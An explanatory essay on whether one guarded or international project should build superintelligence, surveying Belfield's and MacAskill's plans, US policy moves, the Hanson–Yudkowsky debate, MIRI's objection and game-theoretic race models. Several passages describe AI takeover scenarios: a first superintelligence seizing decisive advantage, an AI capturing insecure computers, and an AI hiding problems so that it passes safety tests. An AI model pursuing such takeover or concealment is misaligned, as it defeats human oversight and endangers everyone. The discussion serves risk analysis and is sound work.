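Foreign governments would worry about a purely American project however carefully it tested its models. Gladstone AI argues in *America's Superintelligence Project* that rivals would try to sabotage one. Belfield and the philosopher William MacAskill both propose bringing in American allies, but their plans give those allies very different powers. MacAskill's plan, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty.

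| | Allied partnership (Belfield) | "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Governments and companies invest jointly | 52% United States, 15% other founders, 10% for all countries in good standing, 23% for sale |
| Decisions | The US government decides after consulting its partners | Votes in proportion to equity, with two thirds needed for major decisions |
| Outside projects | Absorbed gradually through control of chip sales | Large training runs only with permission |
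| Security | Computers in the United States under American guard | Computers split between the United States and other founders, with divided weights |
| Benefits | Access for partners, with the most for the United States | Profits for investors, and a share for co-operating non-members |

Members of Belfield's partnership would start by ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance, building one data centre and training one frontier model. They would then decide whether to pay for a larger one. If this went well, chip makers would give the partnership priority on their best chips, and might eventually sell them to nobody else. Private companies could join, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. They would not face an outright ban, but any company unable to buy the chips could not train a frontier model.

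He compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He judges the allied project to be the most legitimate, safe, peaceful and cooperative, and the hardest to misuse. But he thinks a national project would be more secure, and that private and national projects would both be more feasible. One of his better arguments is that an American president would find it difficult to secretly plan a surprise attack with AI if allied officials and several companies knew about every large training run, so China would have less reason to fear one.

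Belfield thinks formal voting could lead to deadlock or to allies outvoting Washington, which the US government would be unlikely to accept. Allies could still complain or leave. Early on, a threat to leave would matter because the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. Once the system was finished and running on American soil, allies would have much less to bargain with.

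MacAskill wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. In his plan, the founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States could win ordinary votes alone but would need other members' support for major decisions, such as which company builds the AGI, when to release a model, and what limits to put on its values. One limit he proposes is that the AI not be loyal to any single country or person.

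However, share sales to companies could give the United States the two-thirds majority by itself. Companies may buy some of the 23 per cent that is for sale, but their shares carry no votes. If they bought all of it, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of the votes would be 52/77, or 67.5 per cent. MacAskill's summary would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members to agree, but his draft treaty leaves that rule out. The summary also bans all frontier training outside the project, while the treaty lets members train a model above 10^27 FLOP if the organisation approves and can verify that the model won't be able to automate much AI research.

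MacAskill would divide the encrypted weights among the founding members, for example with Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the secret number is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the secret, but one holder alone learns nothing about it, because lines of every slope pass through a single point. More complicated curves can require three holders, or six. Dividing the weights would protect a stored copy, but the members would have to put them back together to run the model, and a thief could then try to steal the working copy.

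Every founding government would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill suspects the United States would reject this. As an alternative, he suggests that each founding government own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

He offers countries outside the project a reason not to attack it. Countries that neither attack members nor train large models without permission would receive some of the profits, access to released models, and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. They would share half of their 10 per cent stake equally and half by population. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. The treaty invites China to join, whereas Belfield would exclude it because of the risk of espionage and negotiate with it later.

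MacAskill tentatively prefers this arrangement to a purely American project, private companies under regulation, or a project led by the United Nations. He has become more hesitant since first writing the note, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. He still sees value in having a detailed plan ready in case political opinion changes suddenly.

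### What the US government has done

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it and is linking its 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and federal scientific data through a common platform. A month later, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which remain competitors. *They Announced Genesis in Public* (Coleman, 2026) is a newsletter post that treats the programme as a psychological operation, so it is unreliable on the programme's purpose, but it includes some figures for its size. Coleman reports that the agreements are not contracts, that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and that companies have promised about $2.5 billion in computing power and access to models. The federal sum is about a twenty-fifth of the Manhattan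 Project's peak spending, scaled to today's economy.

In June 2026 the government intervened more directly. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and said that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as de facto licensing.

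On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a week after he met the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with others including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its job is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, but *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have. He said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

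None of these measures merges the companies, moves their computers to a common site or reserves frontier training for one organisation. The export controls came closest to the powers a single project would need, but they applied to two models that Anthropic had already trained, and kept them off the market for 19 days.

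## The theoretical case for one project getting there first

Supporters of a single project usually start from four premises:

1. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, for itself or for the people who control it.
2. If it is aligned, it can prevent anyone from building an unsafe one.
3. Making sure that it is aligned takes time.
4. Only a project without close rivals has that time.

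If all four premises are true, the world should want one careful project to get well ahead of everybody else. The premises come from several works published over about two decades, and those works don't entirely agree.

### Where the premises come from

Yudkowsky (2001) made an early version of the claim about dominance in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He expected that a single self-improving program would become superintelligent very quickly, perhaps within hours. It would then develop nanotechnology as fast as physical experiments allowed, giving it, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

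He assumed such a powerful AI because he thought it the most likely outcome, and because he thought a cautious designer should assume it. To be cautious, someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue might assume half the expected number of paying drivers, while the engineer might assume ten times the expected number, most of them in heavy trucks. An AI that stays safe with almost unlimited power should also be safe controlling traffic lights. This argument from caution is sensible advice for designing an AI, but it gives no reason to expect that one project will dominate the world.

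In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) called this idea the first-mover effect. It exists if the future depends mainly on whichever mind first passes some threshold of intelligence, such as the ability to keep improving itself. His example was that humans and chimpanzees are very close relatives, but humans got slightly further first and ended up with all the technology. If AI works the same way, a small group can solve the problem for everyone, because somebody only has to build a safe system once. But they have to succeed on the first try, before anyone less careful finishes. He added that a strategy should not leave the world worse off if a sharp jump in intelligence never comes.

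Bostrom argues that a singleton, one agency able to stop all the others, could be desirable because some problems may be unsolvable while many independent powers exist at the top level. Arms races are the obvious example, and they are costly even when they don't end in war. A singleton could end them. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form, and he later discussed at length how AI could lead to one in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

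His reasoning gives only limited support to a secluded project. A singleton could also form gradually, for example if a moral code spread because people who followed it favoured each other. He hoped a singleton would prevent, among other dangers, a state or small group from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it against everyone else. He thought a singleton created before anyone had such a lead might share the benefits more equally than one created by whoever gained it. He also pointed out that when a state fails, other countries limit the damage because they can overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to do this.

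*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. A laboratory could align its own system perfectly and still be destroyed by someone else's. A local solution becomes global only if everyone agrees to adopt it or the first safe AI becomes a singleton.

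They sort global solutions into four groups: no AI, one AI that prevents others, many AIs that police each other, and humans who merge with AI. Under "one AI" they include a project modelled on the Manhattan Project that gathers the best researchers. This could keep one organisation from building the AI while another holds the knowledge of how to make it safe. They also argue that the first project may be the most careful, because the scientists who built the first atomic bomb studied whether it could ignite the atmosphere, while the Soviet Union later exploded a bomb over its own troops. A handful of nuclear programmes is weak evidence for such a trend. They also warn that if governments expect the first AI to take over the world, they have a reason to turn AI into a weapon.

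### How much time caution takes

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent", in which an AI that is improving itself waits for its programmers to catch up. It might count its own improvements, slow down and call the programmers after 50,000 unchecked ones, and stop completely if it reached 51,000 before they arrived. This caution takes time, and a rival AI without the rule would keep improving while the programmers reviewed the changes. He therefore advised that the shorter a project's lead, the faster its controlled ascent should be.

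In general, though, he expected safety to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, so a careless project would gain little by skipping it. Differences in money and talent would matter more. He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that developers could evolve an AI by trial and error instead of designing it. Safety could then become the largest part of the work, and a project that skipped it would finish first. He wrote that humanity might survive ten leading projects under those conditions, "but not a hundred". Developers now train neural networks whose inner workings they don't design, so today's situation looks closer to the exception than to his main forecast.

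The premises about dominance and time are also hard to reconcile. Suppose a project is three months ahead when its AI systems begin to do research thirty times faster than people. Before the next project reaches the same point, the leader can do research that would have taken people seven and a half years. That might well be decisive, but the people who have to check the work still get only three months. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that such rapid change would leave no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. The project could also use its AI systems for safety research, but only as far as it could trust them.

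If progress is slow, the supervisors might have years, but their rivals would also have years to catch up, and the leader might never be able to stop them. A project therefore needs a lead that is both long in calendar time and large enough to be decisive. A long lead is harder to get when progress is fast, and a decisive one is harder to get when it is slow. Banning rival projects avoids this problem, because a project with no legal competitors would have time even if it weren't brilliant.

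### Does progress concentrate or leak?

The best-known argument about whether one project could pull far ahead was between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, on a blog in late 2008. MIRI later published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely quickly.

Hanson asked readers to imagine being investors who receive a business plan from a company called UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools. UberTool plans to keep its main improvements to itself, use them to improve its tools further, and come out of seclusion only when it can undercut almost every industry in the world. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Groups of tools do sometimes improve each other quickly, but he counted no more than three occasions in history when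 this substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals video conferencing, hypertext and the first mouse most of them had ever seen. Despite this large head start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought that even a visit to the future to see modern software wouldn't have helped them much. Useful tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small insights come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

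Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. A lead grows if past wins help a team win again, or if success depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if competitors can copy each other or need each other's products. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all trace of any others on Earth, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed the difference mainly to information, which leaked much more easily by then, partly because competitors shared more standards.

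Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He cared most about how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement, which he thought explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. A better mouse made Engelbart's programmers a little more productive but no more intelligent, whereas an AI that redesigns itself would be changing the intelligence that does the designing. Yudkowsky also expected less sharing. Scientists who broadly agree on what they want will share an invention like the mouse, but teams with different values may not share when they think the first to finish takes everything. An AI that seized poorly defended computers across the internet could also defend them against other AIs. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs should accumulate more of an advantage than human teams with good tools.

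One precedent, human evolution, shows that a small difference in intelligence can have enormous effects, but it took place over millions of years, and chimpanzees couldn't copy human advances the way a rival AI project could by reading the leader's research or hiring its engineers. The other precedent, Engelbart's team, is much closer to an AI company, but his tools always needed people to improve them.

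So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind the leading language models, and their competitors used it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within about a year Google and Anthropic had models of similar ability. The leading companies' models remain close in ability, and open-weight models still trail them by only months. A company might have a larger lead that it hasn't disclosed, but no company has used an early lead to shut the others out.

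For most of this period, however, people did most of the research. If AI systems take it over, the feedback that Yudkowsky described becomes much stronger. MIRI describes two opposing pressures, and nobody knows which will be stronger. Each improvement makes AI better at finding more, but developers find the easiest ones first.

A company's lead grows if its better AI adds to the lead faster than imitation by rivals reduces it. Suppose a company is six months ahead, and imitation removes half of its lead each year. If its AI adds 20 per cent to the lead each year, the lead shrinks by 30 per cent annually, to about two months after three years. If its AI adds 80 per cent, the lead grows by 30 per cent annually, to about 13 months after three years. The two cases look the same at first, and rivals may not notice the difference for some time.

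*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the think tank RAND, models a more detailed version of this problem. It tracks the gaps between two competing economies in AI quality, AI use and hardware. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI and profits that pay for more hardware. Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some, the follower caught up, and in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance.

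Sytsma found that a leader could reach dominance through AI that improves itself, but that profits and experience could be enough without it. A follower that acted early could often delay or prevent this slower kind of dominance, whereas an intelligence explosion was generally hard to counter once it had begun. Sytsma assumed that AGI could perfectly replace human workers and that nobody lost control of it. His results therefore concern whether a leader could dominate and don't address whether its system would be safe.

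The slower route to dominance is also hard to pursue in seclusion, because it depends on selling AI to many users. A project that released nothing before reaching superintelligence would have to rely on self-improvement or government money. A secluded project keeps its own ideas from leaking out and can still read outsiders' work as long as they keep publishing. A worldwide ban on other projects would end much of that publishing, and the project would then have to find most of Hanson's thousands of small insights by itself.

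### Drawing from a deck of cards

Another argument for having few projects holds even if none of them gets far ahead. Yudkowsky imagined a future in which one AI after another becomes superintelligent and rules its own territory. Most of them are good, but he argued that one will eventually be an aggressor, just as someone who keeps turning over cards will eventually reach the ace of spades. That AI would destroy everybody who isn't behind impregnable defences.

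Suppose each project has a chance *p* of producing an AI that nobody can control. If there are *n* projects and their results are independent, the chance that they all avoid this is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one produces such an AI is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 10 per cent, that chance is 10 per cent for one project and about 41 per cent for five.

| Number of projects | Independent, *p* = 1% | Independent, *p* = 10% | Same error in all, *p* = 10% |
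|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 10% |

The last column shows what happens if every project would make the same mistake. This could happen if they all used the same training method, which would either work for everyone or fail for everyone. The number of projects would then make no difference. Real companies use similar methods but have different staff and procedures, so their risks are probably only partly shared. For example, each project might face a 5 per cent chance of a shared flaw, plus enough separate risk to bring its total risk to 10 per cent. The chance that at least one of five fails is then about 27.5 per cent.

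On these figures, merging five independent projects reduces the risk as long as the single project's own chance of failure, *p*, stays below 41 per cent. The threshold falls to 27.5 per cent in the mixed case, and to 10 per cent if all five would have made the same mistake. Isolation could raise *p*, for instance if the staff hear from fewer critics or put all their effort into one approach. But competition may also raise *p* by rushing everyone, in which case a merger could lower it.

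The card argument is hard to combine with the first-mover effect. If the first superintelligence can stop all others, only its card matters. Five projects would then carry a 10 per cent risk between them, the same as one, unless racing made the winner less safe. The risks add up only if several projects finish and none can stop the rest. Someone who believes that the first AI will take over can still argue that a single project would have more time, but shouldn't also count the 41 per cent risk.

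The formula also assumes that any one failure is fatal. Turchin and colleagues consider an alternative in which many AIs police one another and contain any that goes wrong. If containment works four times out of five, each project's effective risk falls from 10 to 2 per cent. Five projects together then have a risk of 9.6 per cent, slightly less than the 10 per cent risk of a single project with no other AI to contain it. But if attack is much easier than defence, as Yudkowsky feared, containment would rarely work.

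Merging projects doesn't guarantee that only one dangerous system gets built, because a single centre would probably train a series of increasingly powerful systems. If ten of them each carried an independent 10 per cent risk, the total risk would be about 65 per cent, the same as for ten projects that stopped after one system each. To get the benefit of merging, the centre also has to build fewer dangerous systems than the separate projects would have.

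### MIRI's objection

MIRI, which once hoped to run a project of this kind, now rejects the idea. Its *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* considers a world with one internationally controlled project and a ban on all others, and concludes that "by far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die." In MIRI's view, a central group could not align superintelligence any better than scattered groups could. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the question *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* by saying that an international team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any more than one alchemist can.

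In the calculation above, they believe that *p* is close to 1. They give no figure, but if it were 95 per cent, having one project instead of five independent ones would lower the chance of disaster only from nearly 100 per cent to 95 per cent.

Alchemists failed to make gold because nobody yet knew about atomic nuclei. Physicists have since made tiny amounts of it in particle accelerators, so the comparison with alchemy describes a lack of knowledge rather than an impossible task. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that humanity should eventually build smarter-than-human AI, but they would first invest in making adult humans more intelligent. Supporters of a guarded centre hope to get the missing knowledge by experimenting on AI systems there. Much of the disagreement is about whether they can get it before one of those systems becomes too dangerous.

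Even people who doubt that a centre could solve alignment might favour one because a single project is easier to halt. A government that sees a warning sign could switch off one set of computers, instead of having to persuade several companies and perhaps other countries to stop. MIRI accepts this, but answers that it only helps if the people in charge shut the project down. If the aim is a moratorium, it makes more sense to ask for one directly.

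Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the people in charge of such a centre would keep saying no. Its head might have to refuse thousands of research proposals over several decades, while optimistic scientists promised a cure for cancer, and managers tend to think that their job is to approve work. The operators at Chernobyl went ahead with their safety test after three previous attempts, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays in quick succession. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that three delays may be the human limit. These cases illustrate well how pressure builds up, but both ended in disaster, and many organisations have cancelled a fourth attempt without anybody writing about it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they know less about institutions than about AI.

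MIRI describes one version of a central project that it can't quite call suicidal. A weak AI would read medical papers and translate the facts into a special-purpose language, leaving out anything about people, programming or the wider world. Researchers would train a second AI only on those facts, so that it might find cures before it learned much about psychology, strategy or how to build better AI. At the first warning sign, they would stop for good rather than try fixes until the sign disappeared, because an AI that had learned to hide the problem would pass the same tests.

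MIRI says it would trust at most about ten people to run such a project. It doesn't think governments should take its word for who those people are, and it would still prefer not to try.

Yudkowsky used to think a moratorium was hopeless. In 2001 he called giving up AI worldwide "implausible to the point of impossibility", and suggested that anyone who thought they could halt progress in computing should first try to get rid of all nuclear weapons. He expected computers to become so powerful that a lone hacker in a basement could build an AI, and he feared that a ban would leave the lead to groups that cared less about safety. Instead, frontier training has come to need huge data centres, which are easier to find and inspect. This makes a moratorium easier to enforce, but it also makes it easier for governments to enforce a monopoly for a central project. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such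 a project would need a ban everywhere else to have enough time, so both plans depend on much the same treaty. A government that wants the benefits of AI may be readier to sign if the treaty leaves one laboratory open, but MIRI worries that the government would then never close that laboratory.

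## Mathematical models of races between projects

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition affects safety. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

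Every team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

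Suppose teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They are all in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains the difference, *se*, each time the cut changes the result. The expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
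- With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and its AI is now less likely to be safe. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss. That gives *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), capped at 1.

With *μ* = *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a race of two and 0.2 in a race of five. Extra teams lower safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the benefit of a small cut in safety stays the same. Enmity also lowers safety because it makes beating a rival more valuable. A high *μ* raises safety because teams then differ so much in ability that a small cut rarely changes who wins.

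### When everybody knows

If all capabilities are public, only the two best teams matter. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore won't try to overtake as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1, because that is the highest level at which the runner-up won't try to overtake it.

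A leader with a large advantage can be careful and still win, but large advantages are rare. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as more teams join. With two teams and *μ* = *e* = 1, only one race in four leaves the leader safer than it would have been in ignorance.

| Teams (*μ* = *e* = 1) | Safety when nobody knows any capability | Average safety when all capabilities are public |
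|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they would rarely win otherwise. Extra teams can make the race safer here because the winner is less likely to be weak. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

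This last case is the closest to a secluded project, which can hide its progress from rivals but still knows its own capability. Secrecy therefore doesn't create the complete ignorance that is safest in the model. With *μ* = *e* = 1, average safety is the same whether teams know everyone's capability or only their own. With two teams and *μ* = 2, secrecy raises average safety from 0.58 to 0.67, but if *μ* and *e* are both 0.5, secrecy lowers it from 0.33 to 0.22. The model also can't represent a team that is badly wrong about its rivals, as the Manhattan Project's scientists were about a German bomb effort that had already been abandoned.

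### Merging teams

The paper recommends encouraging groups to merge in most situations, and reducing enmity by building trust and sharing technology. But a partial merger could increase enmity while reducing the number of teams. If *μ* = 1, five companies with *e* = 0.4 that don't know their capabilities choose a safety level of 0.5. If they merge into two hostile national projects with *e* = 1, the level is still 0.5, so the merger doesn't improve safety. Two teams with *e* = 0.5 would choose total safety without merging.

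A lone team has nobody to beat, so it gains nothing by cutting precautions and chooses *s* = 1. In the model, its AI is then certain to be safe, because *s* represents both the team's level of precaution and the probability that its AI is safe. This result concerns the team's motives, not whether it knows how to align a superintelligence, which MIRI doubts.

One can add skill to the model by assuming that even a team taking every precaution builds a safe AI only one time in ten. This doesn't change the teams' choices, because it reduces the value of every outcome they care about by the same proportion. Going from five ignorant teams to one then raises the chance of a safe AI from 2 to 10 per cent, which still leaves a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

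### Newer models with time in them

Teams in the 2013 model choose once, so nobody can pause or respond to a rival. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a months-long race from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Safety research continues throughout, so a slower race allows more time to learn how to prevent a catastrophe.

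| Who sets the pace | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five competing laboratories | 15 months | 81% |
| Three competing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| Two competing laboratories | 28 months | 53% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for three laboratories are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The other rows show how the result changes from that starting point, so their accuracy depends on the scenario's. A single owner of all the laboratories would have much the same incentives that the common rule creates. Most of the difference comes from the commercial prize for being early, which one laboratory can win from another but doesn't grow if they all speed up.

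If each of three competing laboratories has to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent, because they respond by racing faster. One laboratory slowing down alone also achieves much less than a common rule. Delay helps only because safety researchers learn more as time passes. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong the period of living with dangerous models, and even a single owner would have no reason to do it.

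Other recent work gives more qualified support to merging. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In the paper, consolidation improves welfare in some environments but not others. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can also make firms too slow, because each waits to learn from the others' experiments, which a single project could not do.

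### Restraint without a merger

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two competing firms would slow down voluntarily. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, up to a maximum of 1. Safety improves at a fixed rate *g*, which is less than 1, and both firms risk losing everything whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and falls at a rate *β* with its rival's.

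The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either would earn more by racing. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing forever is not an equilibrium. Even against a rival that never slows down, a leader does better by staying at the safe level for a while, since the leader's model creates the risk. Between these limits, both racing and restraint are possible, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, for example, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

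This is more hopeful than the 2013 model, since a leader might pause and let its rival catch up, after which both would go at the safe speed. But the leader pauses only if safety isn't too far behind, and otherwise prefers to keep racing.

Secrecy makes this kind of restraint harder. If firms can hide new models for some time before releasing them, one that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of hazard, restraint then survives only if the delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals was harmful because a team could then tell exactly how much safety to give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same knowledge helps because each side can check that the other is keeping to the safe pace. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish all their discoveries immediately cannot get ahead of one another, so the race stops.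 That requires sharing the technology itself, and Gan notes that real publication comes late, leaves things out and reaches foreign rivals.

Fear of disaster restrains racers only if slowing down makes a disaster less likely. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it, so it cancels out when they compare moving first with moving second. They race because they still fear being second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about countries. In its model, a country that races has a safety level of 0.85, compared with 1 under a moratorium. If losing a safe race isn't very bad for a country, self-interest can lead both the frontrunner and the laggard to stop.

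These models assume that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. People who fell behind took more risks, whereas in the 2013 model with public capabilities, a runner-up that is far enough behind gives up. The experimenters had also predicted that the level of risk would affect behaviour, but the data didn't support this. The game was simplified, and heads of government may behave differently, but the result is a warning for anyone who hopes that a big enough lead will persuade rivals to give up.

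The number of competitors may also change during a race. Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that states can cooperate fairly easily while nobody knows how to build AGI. Once researchers have divided the problem into parts that engineers can work on at the same time, a huge budget could greatly speed up progress. Governments that had been content to wait might then suddenly start their own projects. A single project that found a way to divide the problem and let others see it could therefore create new rivals.

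### The size of present leads

Leads in practice are short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Several major open models since 2024 have been about two to six months behind at release, so the short lead isn't temporary.

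Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months for 2026 using its own index. Barry puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A project could therefore have a comfortable lead in one dangerous ability and hardly any in another. Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case their real lead is longer.

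The nearest competitor may be closer than the best open model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei also announces that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the delay. A reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pre-training and be using its computers for the next stage anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this.

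Anthropic delayed one training run by six weeks, which would be about half of a three-month lead. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic didn't stop its other research.

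This helps a project that wants to fix a specific problem before training a model. It can, for example, take six weeks to secure its weights and lose only a few days of progress. But a project that needs more time to solve alignment before dangerous AI arrives gains only those few days. To delay dangerous AI by six weeks, it would have to slow down nearly all its capability research, and it would then use up its lead at close to the full rate.

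Anthropic has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A rule like this slows the use of AI to build better AI, so its effects accumulate, unlike the effect of one late training run.

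The 2013 model measures capability and precautions on the same scale, so it can be used to estimate roughly how much safety a lead allows. Suppose full precautions would take a year, and each month of work adds equally to the chance of success. A three-month lead then equals 0.25 on that scale. If rivals know about the lead and *e* = 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.25. It could maintain total safety if full precautions took three months or less.

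Gan's figures suggest something similar. He set the speed of safety learning so that a 12-month pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a three-month pause at the start of the race would reduce it to about 66 per cent. A later pause would help less, because the models already built would remain dangerous during it. However, he assumes that researchers learn about safety equally fast at every stage. If they learn much more from advanced models, a project should save its lead for later.

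Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI systems helping with safety research, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If that failed, he would keep developing AI as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

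## The problem of the winner's power

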